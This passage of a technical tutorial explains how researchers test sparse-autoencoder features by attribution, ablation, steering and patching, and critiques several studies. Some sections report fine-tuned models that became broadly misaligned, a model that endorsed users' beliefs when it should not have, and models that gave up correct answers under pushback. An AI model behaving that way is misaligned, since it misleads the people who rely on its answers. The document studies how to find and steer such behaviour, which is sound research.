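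Attribution estimates the effects of all these ablations at once, using one ordinary run and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) derives it from mean ablation, which replaces a feature's value with its average over many prompts.

Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$, $\bar a$ the average activation, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. The latent's value is taken to be the projection $x = a_t \cdot d_i$, and its average is $\bar x = \bar a \cdot d_i$. The loss $L$ is minus the log probability that the model gives to a completion, meaning the text that follows the prompt. Mean ablation changes the loss by

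$$\Delta L = L(\bar x) - L(x)$$

If the loss changes roughly in a straight line between $x$ and $\bar x$, its slope at $x$ is enough to estimate the difference. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$L(\bar x) \approx L(x) + L'(x)\,(\bar x - x)$$

With $g_t$ as the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole activation, the slope along the latent's direction is $g_t \cdot d_i$. Substituting gives the attribution:

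$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

A positive value means ablating the latent would make the completion less likely. Suppose the mismatch latent in the checked sum is 5 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on "wrong" by 0.02 nats (units of natural-log probability). The attribution is $-(-0.02) \times 5 = 0.10$ nats. Ablating the latent should therefore reduce the probability of "wrong" by about a tenth, for example from 0.80 to 0.72.

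The table also includes invented values for three other latents. The last one represents a request for harsh criticism. This latent would make "wrong" more likely, but it is no more active than usual on this prompt.

| Latent | Gradient of the loss | Activation above average | Attribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digits do not match" | −0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |
| "Say wrong" | −0.05 | 8 | 0.40 |
| "Correcting someone" | 0 | 40 | 0 |
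| "User wants harsh criticism" | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

A ranking by activation would put "correcting someone" first, although it is an after-effect of the verdict. Its attribution is zero, however active it is, because changing it would not affect the word "wrong". A ranking by gradient would put the criticism latent first, although it contributed nothing to this answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the gradient as a way to find latents that could cause a completion, and attribution as a way to find those that did. For the same reason, they recommend calculating attribution on completions the model produced, not on text someone else wrote.

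The trace scores zero only because the loss here covers a single word. If the loss covered the whole reply, both attribution and ablation would show the trace's effect on the polite second sentence.

### When the response is saturated

The straight-line assumption fails when a feature is already so strong that small changes to it barely change the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the example of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. The gradient on the upper flat part is almost zero, but a large reduction in the feature would move the output back down the steep part.

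Suppose the strength of the evidence is $x$, the verdict is $v = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and the log probability of "wrong" rises by 4 nats for each unit of $v$. For an obviously false sum, $x$ is 6 and $v$ is 0.998. The average evidence is 0, which gives a verdict of 0.5.

| Feature | True effect of resetting it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence $x$, reset from 6 to 0 | 1.99 nats | 0.06 nats |
| Verdict $v$, reset from 0.998 to 0.5 | 1.99 nats | 1.99 nats |

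Resetting either feature has the same effect, but attribution scores the evidence about 34 times lower than the verdict. The verdict keeps its full score because the output still responds linearly to it. When a model is very sure of its answer, saturation can therefore bias the ranking by pushing upstream causes below the features that carry the answer.

The toy model with a sharp threshold is an extreme case. Its decision changes only when the evidence crosses zero, so the gradient is zero everywhere else, and attribution gives the upstream cause the same score as the trace.

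Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the slope over several points between the feature's average and its actual value. In the example above, using the midpoints of five equal steps from 0 to 6 gives 1.99 nats for the evidence, which matches the true effect. This takes several backward passes instead of one, but far less computation than ablating every latent. A researcher can also check for saturation by including borderline cases, where the evidence can still change the verdict.

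### Attribution in two misbehaving models

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, tested attribution on two models that sometimes misbehaved. Earlier work at the company, described above, had ranked latents by how much their activation rose after harmful fine-tuning and then tested the top ones by steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing were concerned that the latents with the largest activation differences might not include the ones that mattered most. The earlier method also needs a second, well-behaved version of the model.

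The first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had also become misaligned on other subjects. The researchers found prompts to which it gave both aligned and misaligned replies, and collected 35 pairs, each with one reply of each kind to the same prompt. The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs for it. For both models, they averaged each latent's attribution over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the average for the good reply from the average for the bad one.

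The two replies in a pair share a prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are the same for both. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients for the bad and the good reply, the difference in attribution is

$$\delta_{i,t} - \delta'_{i,t} = -\big((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

An ordinary contrast would show no difference at these positions, but attribution can still identify features of the prompt that made the bad reply more likely.

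Reading features only on the prompt also excludes the after-effects of words in the reply, but it can still pick up the after-effects of a decision the model made while processing the prompt.

The researchers compared each misaligned model with a separate aligned one and took the 100 latents that differed most in attribution and the 100 that differed most in activation. They used each latent to steer the misaligned model away from the behaviour or the aligned model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the results for the first model. In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

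The same latent ranked first by attribution for both models. Of all the latents tested, it also steered most strongly towards each behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent. Its direction promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political writing. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

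These results are good evidence that attribution can find latents worth steering, but weaker evidence that it is a better score than activation difference, because the two lists differed in more than the score. The attribution list came from contrasting one model's good and bad replies, while the activation list came from comparing two models. Fine-tuning can change many activations that have nothing to do with the misbehaviour, so some of attribution's advantage may come from avoiding the second model. A fairer test would apply both scores to one model, taking the activation difference between prompts that usually lead to bad replies and prompts that usually lead to good ones.

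It is also unclear whether the provocative feature helps determine if the model misbehaves or mainly affects its tone when it does. The loss covers the whole reply, so a latent can score highly by making angry vocabulary more likely throughout. Steering with this latent produced aggressive and incendiary text, which a grader could well count as misaligned.

### Why recorded activations cannot replace gradients

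Guo and colleagues compared scores based on recorded activations with attribution more directly, by calculating both on the same models and prompts. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical measure of feature importance ranked one latent first and another 23rd. Ablating the first barely changed the probability, although it altered the activations four times as much as ablating the other. Ablating the other raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering it. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

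As the first section explained, two different computations can agree on every recorded case and still respond differently to an edit. The number of prompts shows how much room this leaves. Eleven prompts can differ from one another along at most ten directions, in a space with thousands. Let $F$ be the model's output as a function of its activations, and let $\zeta$ be a direction along which the recorded activations never vary. For any recorded activation $x_1$, the alternative response

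$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

matches $F$ on every recorded case. If an intervention changes the activations by $\bar u$ on average, its predicted effect differs between the two by $\bar u^{\top}\zeta$, which can be any number. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, no group of comparable prompts had more than eleven members, and typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside the recorded variation.

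They then analysed what goes wrong when a researcher predicts an intervention's effect from a linear probe. Such a probe fits a slope between a latent's activation and the output across prompts. Multiplying that slope by the size of the edit gives the probe-implied change, $\rho$. The attribution, $\alpha$, is the average over prompts of the edit $\Delta$ multiplied by the gradient $\nabla F$:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\top}\nabla F\big] = \bar u^{\top}\gamma + e$$

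Here $\gamma$ is the average gradient and $e$ is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. The covariance matters when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it.

The probe-implied change can take a similar form. Let $\beta$ be the slope of the output on all the activations across prompts, and let $v$ be the pattern of activations that normally accompanies a change of the intended size in the probe's reading. Then $\rho = v^{\top}\beta$, and subtracting $\alpha$ gives three terms:

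$$\rho - \alpha = v^{\top}(\beta - \gamma) + (v - \bar u)^{\top}\gamma - e$$

- **Stein residual**, $v^{\top}(\beta - \gamma)$: the slope across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity on each prompt. This happens when the output responds in a curve, as in the saturated example.
- **Omitted-variable term**, $(v - \bar u)^{\top}\gamma$: the activations that normally change together differ from those the intervention changes. The edit may change one feature while the features that usually accompany it stay the same, or it may act at a token the probe does not read.
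- **Edit-gradient covariance**, $e$: the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. This term is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt, but can be large for ablation.

A trace can produce a large omitted-variable term. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two activations always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is zero.

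The covariance matters for latents that are seldom active. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the gradient is 0.05 on the prompts where it is active and zero on the others. Setting the latent to zero changes the output by −0.5 on the prompts where it is active, or −0.05 averaged over all prompts. Multiplying the average edit of −1 by the average gradient of 0.005 gives only −0.005.

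The gap was large in practice. The experiments used four models and short tasks with known answers, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. For latents selected by the importance measure, attribution was typically only a few per cent of what the probe's slope implied. The researchers also ablated single latents and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change:

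| Model | Typical attribution as a share of the probe's slope | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures are below the 50 per cent expected by chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a latent that was active only at earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the latents had a noticeable attribution but a probe-implied change close to zero. Averaging over all positions mostly fixed this problem, but the probes still overstated the effects overall.

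Attribution also helped choose latents. Among candidates that the importance measure had already selected, the researchers looked for the latent with the strongest response to steering at its maximum observed activation. Attribution ranked that latent first in 16 of 28 comparisons, the importance measure in 3, and the probe's slope in 1. On new prompts, ablating sets of latents chosen by attribution usually had a larger effect than ablating sets chosen by difference in means. Compared with the importance measure, attribution did better on average in three of the four models but worse in Gemma-2-2B.

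Attribution's accuracy depends on the size of the intervention. Its estimates matched the effects of very small steering steps almost exactly, as expected, since a gradient describes the effect of such steps. The estimates still had the right sign for nearly all latents when the steering matched their maximum observed activation. At five times that strength, they were wrong by more than half for most latents. A researcher who plans to steer strongly therefore has to measure the effect at that strength.

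### Why answer-carrying features score highly

Attribution predicts an intervention's effect better than the size of a contrast does, but it measures that effect on an output that comes after the decision. In the table for the checked sum, "say wrong" scores four times as high as "digits do not match", although only the mismatch feature helped determine the verdict.

This can happen without saturation. Suppose that four mismatch latents, one for each kind of arithmetic error, contribute equally to the verdict and are all active on a badly wrong sum. If the model adds their contributions and the verdict reaches the output only through the "say wrong" latent, that latent's attribution is the sum of theirs. If each cause scores 0.10 nats, "say wrong" scores 0.40. The more latents the evidence is spread across, the further each cause scores below the feature that combines their effects.

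A high attribution score shows that a feature affects the output, but not that it comes before the decision. Guo and colleagues likewise separate a latent's attribution from the questions of whether it is necessary, sufficient or the sole mechanism behind a behaviour.

Ranking latents separately at each layer and position keeps late latents from displacing early ones in the ranking. A high score before the earliest plausible commitment point is more informative than the same score after it, although the early latent might still affect the output by a path that bypasses the decision. Researchers can also compute the gradient of an internal sign of the decision, such as activation along a refusal direction, instead of the gradient of the output. When the model is very confident, a low score is a weak reason to discard an early latent, so researchers should check such latents with integrated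 gradients or direct ablation.

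## Testing features by ablation

Attribution only predicts what an ablation would do. To measure the effect, a researcher removes the feature, runs the rest of the model and checks whether the answer changes. The result depends on what the researcher replaces the feature with, how many features they remove together, where in the model they remove them, and what they compare the outcome with.

### Replacing a feature with zero or an average

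To ablate a set $S$ of SAE latents, the researcher edits the activation $h$:

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i\in S}(f_i - r_i)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the latent's activation, $d_i$ is its direction and $r_i$ is the value that replaces $f_i$. The replacement $r_i$ is 0 in zero ablation, the latent's average activation over many prompts in mean ablation, and its activation on another prompt in resample ablation.

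This form of the edit leaves in place whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Tiwari and colleagues used it to set latents to zero. Their SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations, so replacing the activations with the reconstructions would have disturbed the model even with no latents removed.

Suppose a latent in the checked sum has an activation of 10 on false sums and 6 on true ones. On a false sum, zero ablation removes 10 units, although the groups differ by only 4. If the groups are equally large, mean ablation replaces 10 with 8, which removes 2 units. Substituting the value from a true sum removes 4. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures such edits in units of the difference between two matched prompts, which gives the three ablations doses of 2.5, 0.5 and 1. A dose of 1 suits a contrastive study best, because it tests whether the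 difference between the groups accounts for the different answers.

If a latent is inactive on most prompts, its average is close to zero, so it matters little whether the latent is set to zero or to its average. The choice can matter a great deal for attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, setting one head's output to zero reduced a latent for repeated words by 57 per cent, but setting it to its average increased the latent by 7 per cent. The experimenter had already drafted part of a report saying that this head drove the latent. A likely explanation is that the head never produced an output of exactly zero during training, so the rest of the model responded to it unpredictably.

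### Removing one latent or a set

Removing a single latent gives the most specific result, but it can miss a role that several latents share. Removing a set detects shared roles but doesn't show which latents in the set produced the effect. A set of 20 latents could contain one cause and 19 after-effects, and the researcher has to remove smaller subsets to find out.

Removing more latents does not always change more answers. Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the latents that both their truth probe and the model's answer were sensitive to, starting with the highest ranked. The share of answers that changed rose to 31 per cent at 96 latents, then fell to 10 per cent at 126, because the lowest-ranked latents pushed the answer the opposite way. A researcher who tested only the full set would have greatly underestimated these latents' influence, so testing several set sizes is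 more informative than testing one.

### Choosing the layers and tokens

When a researcher ablates a feature at one layer and one token, a later layer may compute it again, or attention may bring the same information from earlier tokens. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues met this problem in Gemma 3 4B while studying how the model represents its assistant persona (*Many Are My Names*, 2026). In a preliminary check, removing a single latent rarely changed behaviour they knew was linked to it, so they relied on steering instead.

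Removing the feature at every layer and token prevents the model from rebuilding it, but the result doesn't show where the feature had its effect. This is a serious problem for separating causes from after-effects, because removing a feature everywhere also changes the output if the feature merely carries the answer.

A better test for an upstream cause removes the feature only before the earliest point where the model could plausibly have committed to an answer, and leaves later layers and tokens untouched. If the answer changes, the feature had some influence at that stage. The researcher still has to measure the answer the model settled on as well as the output.

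### Controls for the size of the edit

Almost any sufficiently large edit changes some answers, so researchers compare ablating the chosen latents with ablating an equally large random set of latents. The random latents should come from those active on the same prompts, because most of a dictionary is inactive at any one time and removing inactive latents does nothing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used stricter controls to study written reasoning. They ran five models with and without written reasoning and recorded which latents were active at the answer token in each run. They then removed the latents active in both runs and measured how far the answer's probability fell in the run without reasoning. As controls, they removed the same number of random latents active in only one of the runs, and then a random set drawn only from the run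 without reasoning. They also removed latents from that run chosen so that the removed vector had the same length (norm) as the one for the shared latents. All of these controls had effects close to zero, far below the effect of removing the shared latents.

However, removing the same number of the most strongly active latents had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. A researcher could therefore have found equally influential latents without looking at the written reasoning. The edits were also at the answer token, where latents that merely carry an answer determined earlier would pass all of these controls.

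*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes an even closer match for a vision model. The control edits have the same norm and position as the real ablation, and one version also keeps each channel's magnitude and changes only the signs. The control then differs from the ablation only in its relation to what the model had computed.

Another useful control is a direction that the researcher found in the same way but rejected after it failed a quality test. If removing the rejected direction changes the behaviour just as much, the ablation probably disturbs the model in some general way.

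Researchers also need to check that the output stays well formed, because a damaged model gives different answers too. Tiwari and colleagues counted how often the model still answered "True" or "False" after an ablation, and it always did. This is a weak check, since a model that was only guessing between the two words would pass it. As a stronger check, they measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation, which is zero when the two are identical. Removing 16 shared latents gave an average divergence of only 0.11 nats.

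### Eleven latents for injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers add a concept's direction to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. The paper does not establish how a model can detect the injection. It suggests that the most mundane explanation is a collection of separate circuits, each with a narrow function.

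An informal study used contrastive analysis to search for the mechanism in Gemma 3 4B. Its author injected four concepts at various layers and strengths, and compared trials in which the model reported the injection with trials in which it didn't. They then calculated Cohen's $d$ for about 262,000 latents at layer 22 and picked out 11 candidates with large effect sizes. The labels of these latents concerned self-monitoring, emotional language and hedging.

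Two tests of 80 trials each followed. The ablation test injected a concept at layer 20 and set all 11 latents to zero at layer 22. The activation test injected nothing and set the latents to their average values from trials with a detected injection. Both edits applied only to the last token position.

| Condition | Model reported an injected concept |
|---|---|
| Injection, latents unchanged | 70.0% |
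| Injection, latents set to zero | 75.0% |
| No injection, latents unchanged | 48.9% |
| No injection, latents activated | 35.0% |

Ablating the latents did not lower the detection rate, and activating them did not produce more false reports. The author concluded that the latents are after-effects that become active because the model has detected an injection. The way the author chose the latents makes this plausible. The model reported an injection in almost half of the trials without one, so in many of the "detected" trials it must have been right by chance. The contrast therefore partly compared yes answers with no answers, whatever the reason for them, and such a comparison will favour features of the reply.

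The ablation result is weaker evidence. If the 70 per cent baseline also came from 80 trials, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 19. Because the rate of false reports is high, only about 21 of the 70 points reflect the injection, so a complete loss of detection would lower the rate to about 49 per cent. The data rule out a loss that large, provided the ablation did not change how readily the model reports an injection. But losing a third of genuine detection would lower the rate by only 7 points, which is within the interval.

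The study also lacks a test in which the latents are set to zero without an injection. If removing them made the model more likely to report an injection whether or not there was one, the extra false reports could hide a loss of genuine detection and keep the total at 75 per cent. There is some reason to suspect this, since activating the same latents reduced false reports by 14 points ($p = 0.024$).

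That reduction is also hard to reconcile with the author's description of the latents as epiphenomenal. If activating them changes what the model reports, they have some influence on the output, perhaps because hedging latents make the model less likely to claim that it noticed something. The study did not test a random set of 11 latents at similar strengths, so it is unclear whether the effect was specific to these ones.

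The location of the edit is a further problem. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so many layers after layer 22 could have recomputed the removed information or drawn on earlier tokens, which the edit left unchanged. Removing the injected concept's own direction at the same layer and token would be a simple check of the method. If the model still reported injections 70 per cent of the time, the ablation would be too narrow to reveal even a known cause.

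Even a reliable null result would not show that detection causes the latents to activate. The injected direction could activate them as it passes through layers 20 to 22, independently of the model's decision. The author acknowledges the single layer, four concepts and fixed prompt as limitations. Other researchers have since traced a circuit for detecting injected concepts. The experiment makes it unlikely that these 11 latents at this position are essential for detection, but it does not establish their causal role.

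### When another feature does the same work

A feature that causes the answer can fail an ablation test because another feature has the same effect. Suppose the model in the checked-sum example labels a sum wrong when its total evidence exceeds 1. Two features, "digits do not match" and "total is too large", each add 1.5 on a particular false sum and nothing on a true one.

| Test | Total evidence | Verdict |
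|---|---|---|
| False sum, no edit | 3.0 | Wrong |
| False sum, either feature removed | 1.5 | Wrong |
| False sum, both features removed | 0 | Right |
| True sum, no edit | 0 | Right |
| True sum, either feature patched in from the false sum | 1.5 | Wrong |

Both features are upstream causes, but removing either one alone doesn't change the verdict, so a researcher may discard both. With patching, both features appear to matter, because patching in either one is enough to make the model reject a true sum.

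Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that this disagreement can arise in a simplified model. Each component $i$ contributes $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to a score on input $x$, and the sign of the total score determines the answer. The researcher works on input $B$ and either patches the component's value from input $A$ or removes the component:

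$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)] \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$$

The effect of patching or ablating a component is the resulting change in the score. The patching effect depends on how much the component differs between the inputs, while the ablation effect depends only on its level on input $B$. Neither effect limits the size of the other.

In a version of Khemais's example with three components, the score is 0.5 plus the sum of their contributions. Each component contributes $-0.5$ on input $B$ and 1 on input $A$, so the score on $B$ is $-1$. Patching any one component adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Ablating any one, which sets its contribution to 0, adds only 0.5, so the score is $-0.5$ and the answer stays the same. Ablating all three raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. If we tested only one component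 at a time, patching would therefore suggest that each one is decisive, while ablation would suggest that none is needed.

In a real model, later components may respond to the removal of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. Khemais assumes instead that the other components stay as they were. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives the example of a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. When a researcher removes a component that promotes this token, the head suppresses the token less, which makes up for part of the loss. The ablation then underestimates how much the removed component normally contributes.

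One remedy is to remove the main candidates first and then test the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this into a score for a candidate $u$, given a set $S$ of components already removed:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal E(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal E(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z$ is the model's vector of output scores, its subscript shows what the researcher has removed (0 for nothing), and $\mathcal E$ measures the size of the change. The score is large for a backup, which has little effect until the main components are gone. An irrelevant component has little effect either way, so its score is close to zero. In the example of two mismatch features, removing the second doesn't change the verdict while the first is present, but reverses it once the first is gone.

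A null result from ablating a set of features is evidence against them only if the set includes everything that does the same job. *From Correlation to Cause* shows how easily a set can leave something out. The study gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". For each of 16 names, an SAE at layer 9 had a latent that was strongly active at the last token when that name was the right continuation. Removing one latent reduced the model's preference for its name by an average of 0.67 logits, where a logit is a token's score before conversion to a probability. Removing it had almost no effect on prompts with other answers.

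Removing 15 such latents together reduced the average preference for the right name only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still answered 98.4 per cent of the prompts correctly. The paper concludes that GPT-2 has redundant pathways for the task. It may well have them, but this test is limited evidence. The ten highest-ranked latents belonged to ten different names, so most of the 15 were irrelevant to any one prompt. The test mostly removed one relevant latent from each prompt, and a loss of 0.67 logits is too small to overturn a preference of 3.71. A direct test of redundancy would remove several latents for the same name.

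Among the study's ten latents, those that distinguished most sharply between a name as the answer and the same name as the distractor tended to have smaller effects when ablated, with a correlation of −0.56. Ten latents are too few to establish the trend, but the result doesn't support using this distinction to choose which latents to ablate. On rephrased sentences, the latents remained strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. An ablation result therefore applies to the kind of prompt tested, and a feature that seems unimportant in one wording may matter more in another.

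### Latents that change a true-or-false answer

Tiwari and colleagues found a positive result in the experiment described earlier, in which they told the model to answer falsely. Removing latents shared by the probe and gradient rankings changed 13 to 27 per cent of its answers, compared with 6 per cent for probe-only latents and 1 per cent for random ones.

The random sets are a poor control because Tiwari and colleagues drew them from the rest of the dictionary, whether or not the latents were active, and removing them barely affected the model's output probabilities. The latents most aligned with the probe are a stricter control. Removing the top 16 of these took away 13.9 per cent of the activation's norm, compared with 5.7 per cent for 16 shared latents, yet changed fewer answers. The size of the edit therefore cannot explain why removing the shared latents changed more answers.

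Further comparisons used sets of 16 latents, with results averaged over five runs:

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

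Removing the latents in the first row changed more answers than removing any other set. These latents were selected by how much they contributed to the probe's reading on actual prompts, so the probe was a useful guide once the researchers took into account how active each latent was. The figure for the gradient ranking is low for a similar reason, since a gradient does not reflect whether the latent is active. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, only slightly more than removing the latents in the first row.

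The gap between the shared and probe-only latents was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues chose latents using half of their 1,600 statements and tested the effect of removing them on the other half. Removing the shared latents still changed more answers, 12.2 per cent compared with 8.5 per cent for the probe-only latents. The larger gap in the main result may partly come from choosing and testing latents on the same statements.

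The earlier count of 86 changes from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way is also less striking when expressed as proportions. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were far fewer "False" answers that could change. The changes were 12.1 per cent of the "True" answers and 4.4 per cent of the "False" ones.

As noted earlier, the instructed answer is already easy to read near layer 20, so these latents may only carry a settled answer to the output. The direction of the changes also supports this reading. Removing the shared latents produced more "False" answers, as expected if they promote the word "True". If they instead represented the truth of a statement, and the model followed the instruction to answer falsely, they would push the model towards "False", and removing them should produce more "True" answers. This argument is not conclusive, because the model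 did not always follow the instruction and gave the correct answer 40 per cent of the time. A more direct test would be to remove the same latents at earlier layers, or at the tokens of the statement itself, and check whether the settled answer changes.

### Controls in a study of capitulation

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used several of the controls that the Gemma 3 4B study lacked. They studied whether a single direction contributes to capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. They asked models general-knowledge questions and then objected to the answers, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

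For each question on which the model kept its answer under some objections and switched under others, they subtracted its average activation when it kept its answer from its average when it switched. They averaged these differences over questions to get a direction. Before collecting data, they decided that a direction would qualify only if it separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions not used to calculate it. It also had to do clearly better than directions calculated from shuffled outcomes.

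They then removed the direction at every layer and measured the effect on a separate set of questions:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Answers switched before removal | Change after removal, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778, passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710, barely passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632, failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

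The most instructive control concerns the model's first answer. Removing the direction also affects the model before the user objects, so the model may get different questions right with and without the ablation. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly. After an objection, it switches its answer on 10 per cent of the 80 easy questions and 50 per cent of the 20 hard ones, or 18 per cent overall. If the ablation only makes the model get the hard questions wrong at first, those questions drop out of the analysis and the rate falls to 10 per cent, although the model is no better at resisting objections.

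Aamir and Bin Adil compared only questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation. Both sides of the comparison therefore contain the same questions, so an easier mix of questions can't be mistaken for an effect on capitulation. The result applies only to questions that meet this condition.

They also used the same software for both sides of the comparison, because different implementations of the same model often produced different replies. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic alone changed the recorded outcome in 10 to 12 per cent of cases, enough to obscure an effect of 4.8 points. Finally, they checked for repetitive, malformed replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, these made up 13.3 per cent of replies both with and without the ablation, so they should not bias the comparison. However, the model was not behaving normally in either condition.

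Aamir and Bin Adil used the direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B as the rejected direction, and they take its lack of a detectable effect as evidence that the ablation does not simply disturb a model in general. But the interval for its effect includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the data do not show that the effect was smaller than the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Llama-3.1-8B does exclude an effect as large as Qwen2.5-7B's. The rejected direction also comes from a different model, which may respond differently to the same kind of edit. Removing random or rejected directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself would be a stronger control.

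Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that a direction's ability to separate the outcomes predicts whether removing it will change behaviour. They ran the ablation on only three models, which is too few to establish this, and left out a fourth, Qwen2.5-14B, whose direction had also qualified. Part of each direction may also reflect the wording of the objection rather than the outcome, because the two outcomes for a question always followed different types of objection.

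The experiment gives good evidence that the direction in Qwen2.5-7B contributes to capitulation, accounting for about a quarter of it. It does not show whether the direction helps the model decide to give in or carries that decision to the reply. Aamir and Bin Adil read the direction at the last token before the second reply, where the model may already have settled on its response, and then removed it throughout the model. Removing it only from early layers while the model processes the objection would help distinguish the two roles.

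## Testing features by steering and patching

Ablating a feature is informative mainly when the feature is active on the prompt. Steering and patching also work when it is inactive, so they can test whether adding the feature is enough to change the answer.

Suppose a researcher adds the "digits do not match" direction while the invented model checks the correct sum "47 + 38 = 85", and the model rejects it. The direction can evidently influence the reply, but adding the "say wrong" direction would produce the same reply without the model detecting any mismatch in the digits. A positive steering result could therefore come from an upstream cause of the answer, a feature that carries the answer, or a direction that plays no part in ordinary runs.

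### Changing the judgement or only the words

Changing the answer format helps distinguish an upstream cause from an answer-carrying feature. If the researcher asks the model to answer "A" when the sum is right and "B" when it is wrong, adding the "digits do not match" feature should make "B" more likely. Adding the "say wrong" feature should do little, because "wrong" is no longer an option.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked four models whether proposed answers to questions were correct. At an intermediate layer, they added a direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives the average rise in the models' preference for the response that meant "correct".

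| Response meaning "correct" | Response meaning "incorrect" | Rise per unit of steering (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2.39 |
| A | B | 1.30 |
| B | A | 0.46 |

Steering promoted whichever letter meant "correct", so it did more than promote one particular word. Comparing the two letter formats gives a rough estimate of how much it promoted the letter itself. If steering adds $j$ logits to the response that means "correct" and $t$ logits to "A" whatever it means, then $j + t = 1.30$ and $j - t = 0.46$. This gives $j = 0.88$ and $t = 0.42$, so directly promoting "A" would account for about a third of the effect in the second row. The estimate assumes that the models translate a judgement into letters equally well in both formats, but they may be worse at the less usual one.

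Directions from late layers are more likely to mix judgement with wording. Jang and colleagues changed the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" and tested how well a direction from the original question still identified correct answers. The change lowered AUROC from 0.786 to 0.783 for a direction from halfway through the layers, and from 0.813 to 0.632 for one from nine-tenths of the depth.

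Jang and colleagues undid most of this loss. They compared activations for the same input under different instructions, found the few directions that changed consistently, and removed these from the judgement direction. This raised the final-layer score on the negated question from 0.650 to 0.802. They did not steer with the two parts separately, but name this as a next step. A direction for judgement alone should promote "Yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct, and "No" when it is asked whether the answer is incorrect. The reply-inversion task applied the same logic to harmfulness.

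### Where to steer

Steering while the model writes its answer can make particular words more likely at every step, regardless of what the model has concluded. Directions from ordinary contrasts are prone to this. According to *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), such contrasts tend to yield a feature that detects a behaviour in the text, but a model usually decides on a behaviour before expressing it.

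As with ablation, the remedy is to stop steering before the earliest plausible commitment point, or at least to steer only on the prompt's tokens, so that the answer's tokens aren't steered directly. Attention can still copy a "say wrong" signal from an earlier token to the answer, so changing the answer format is still useful.

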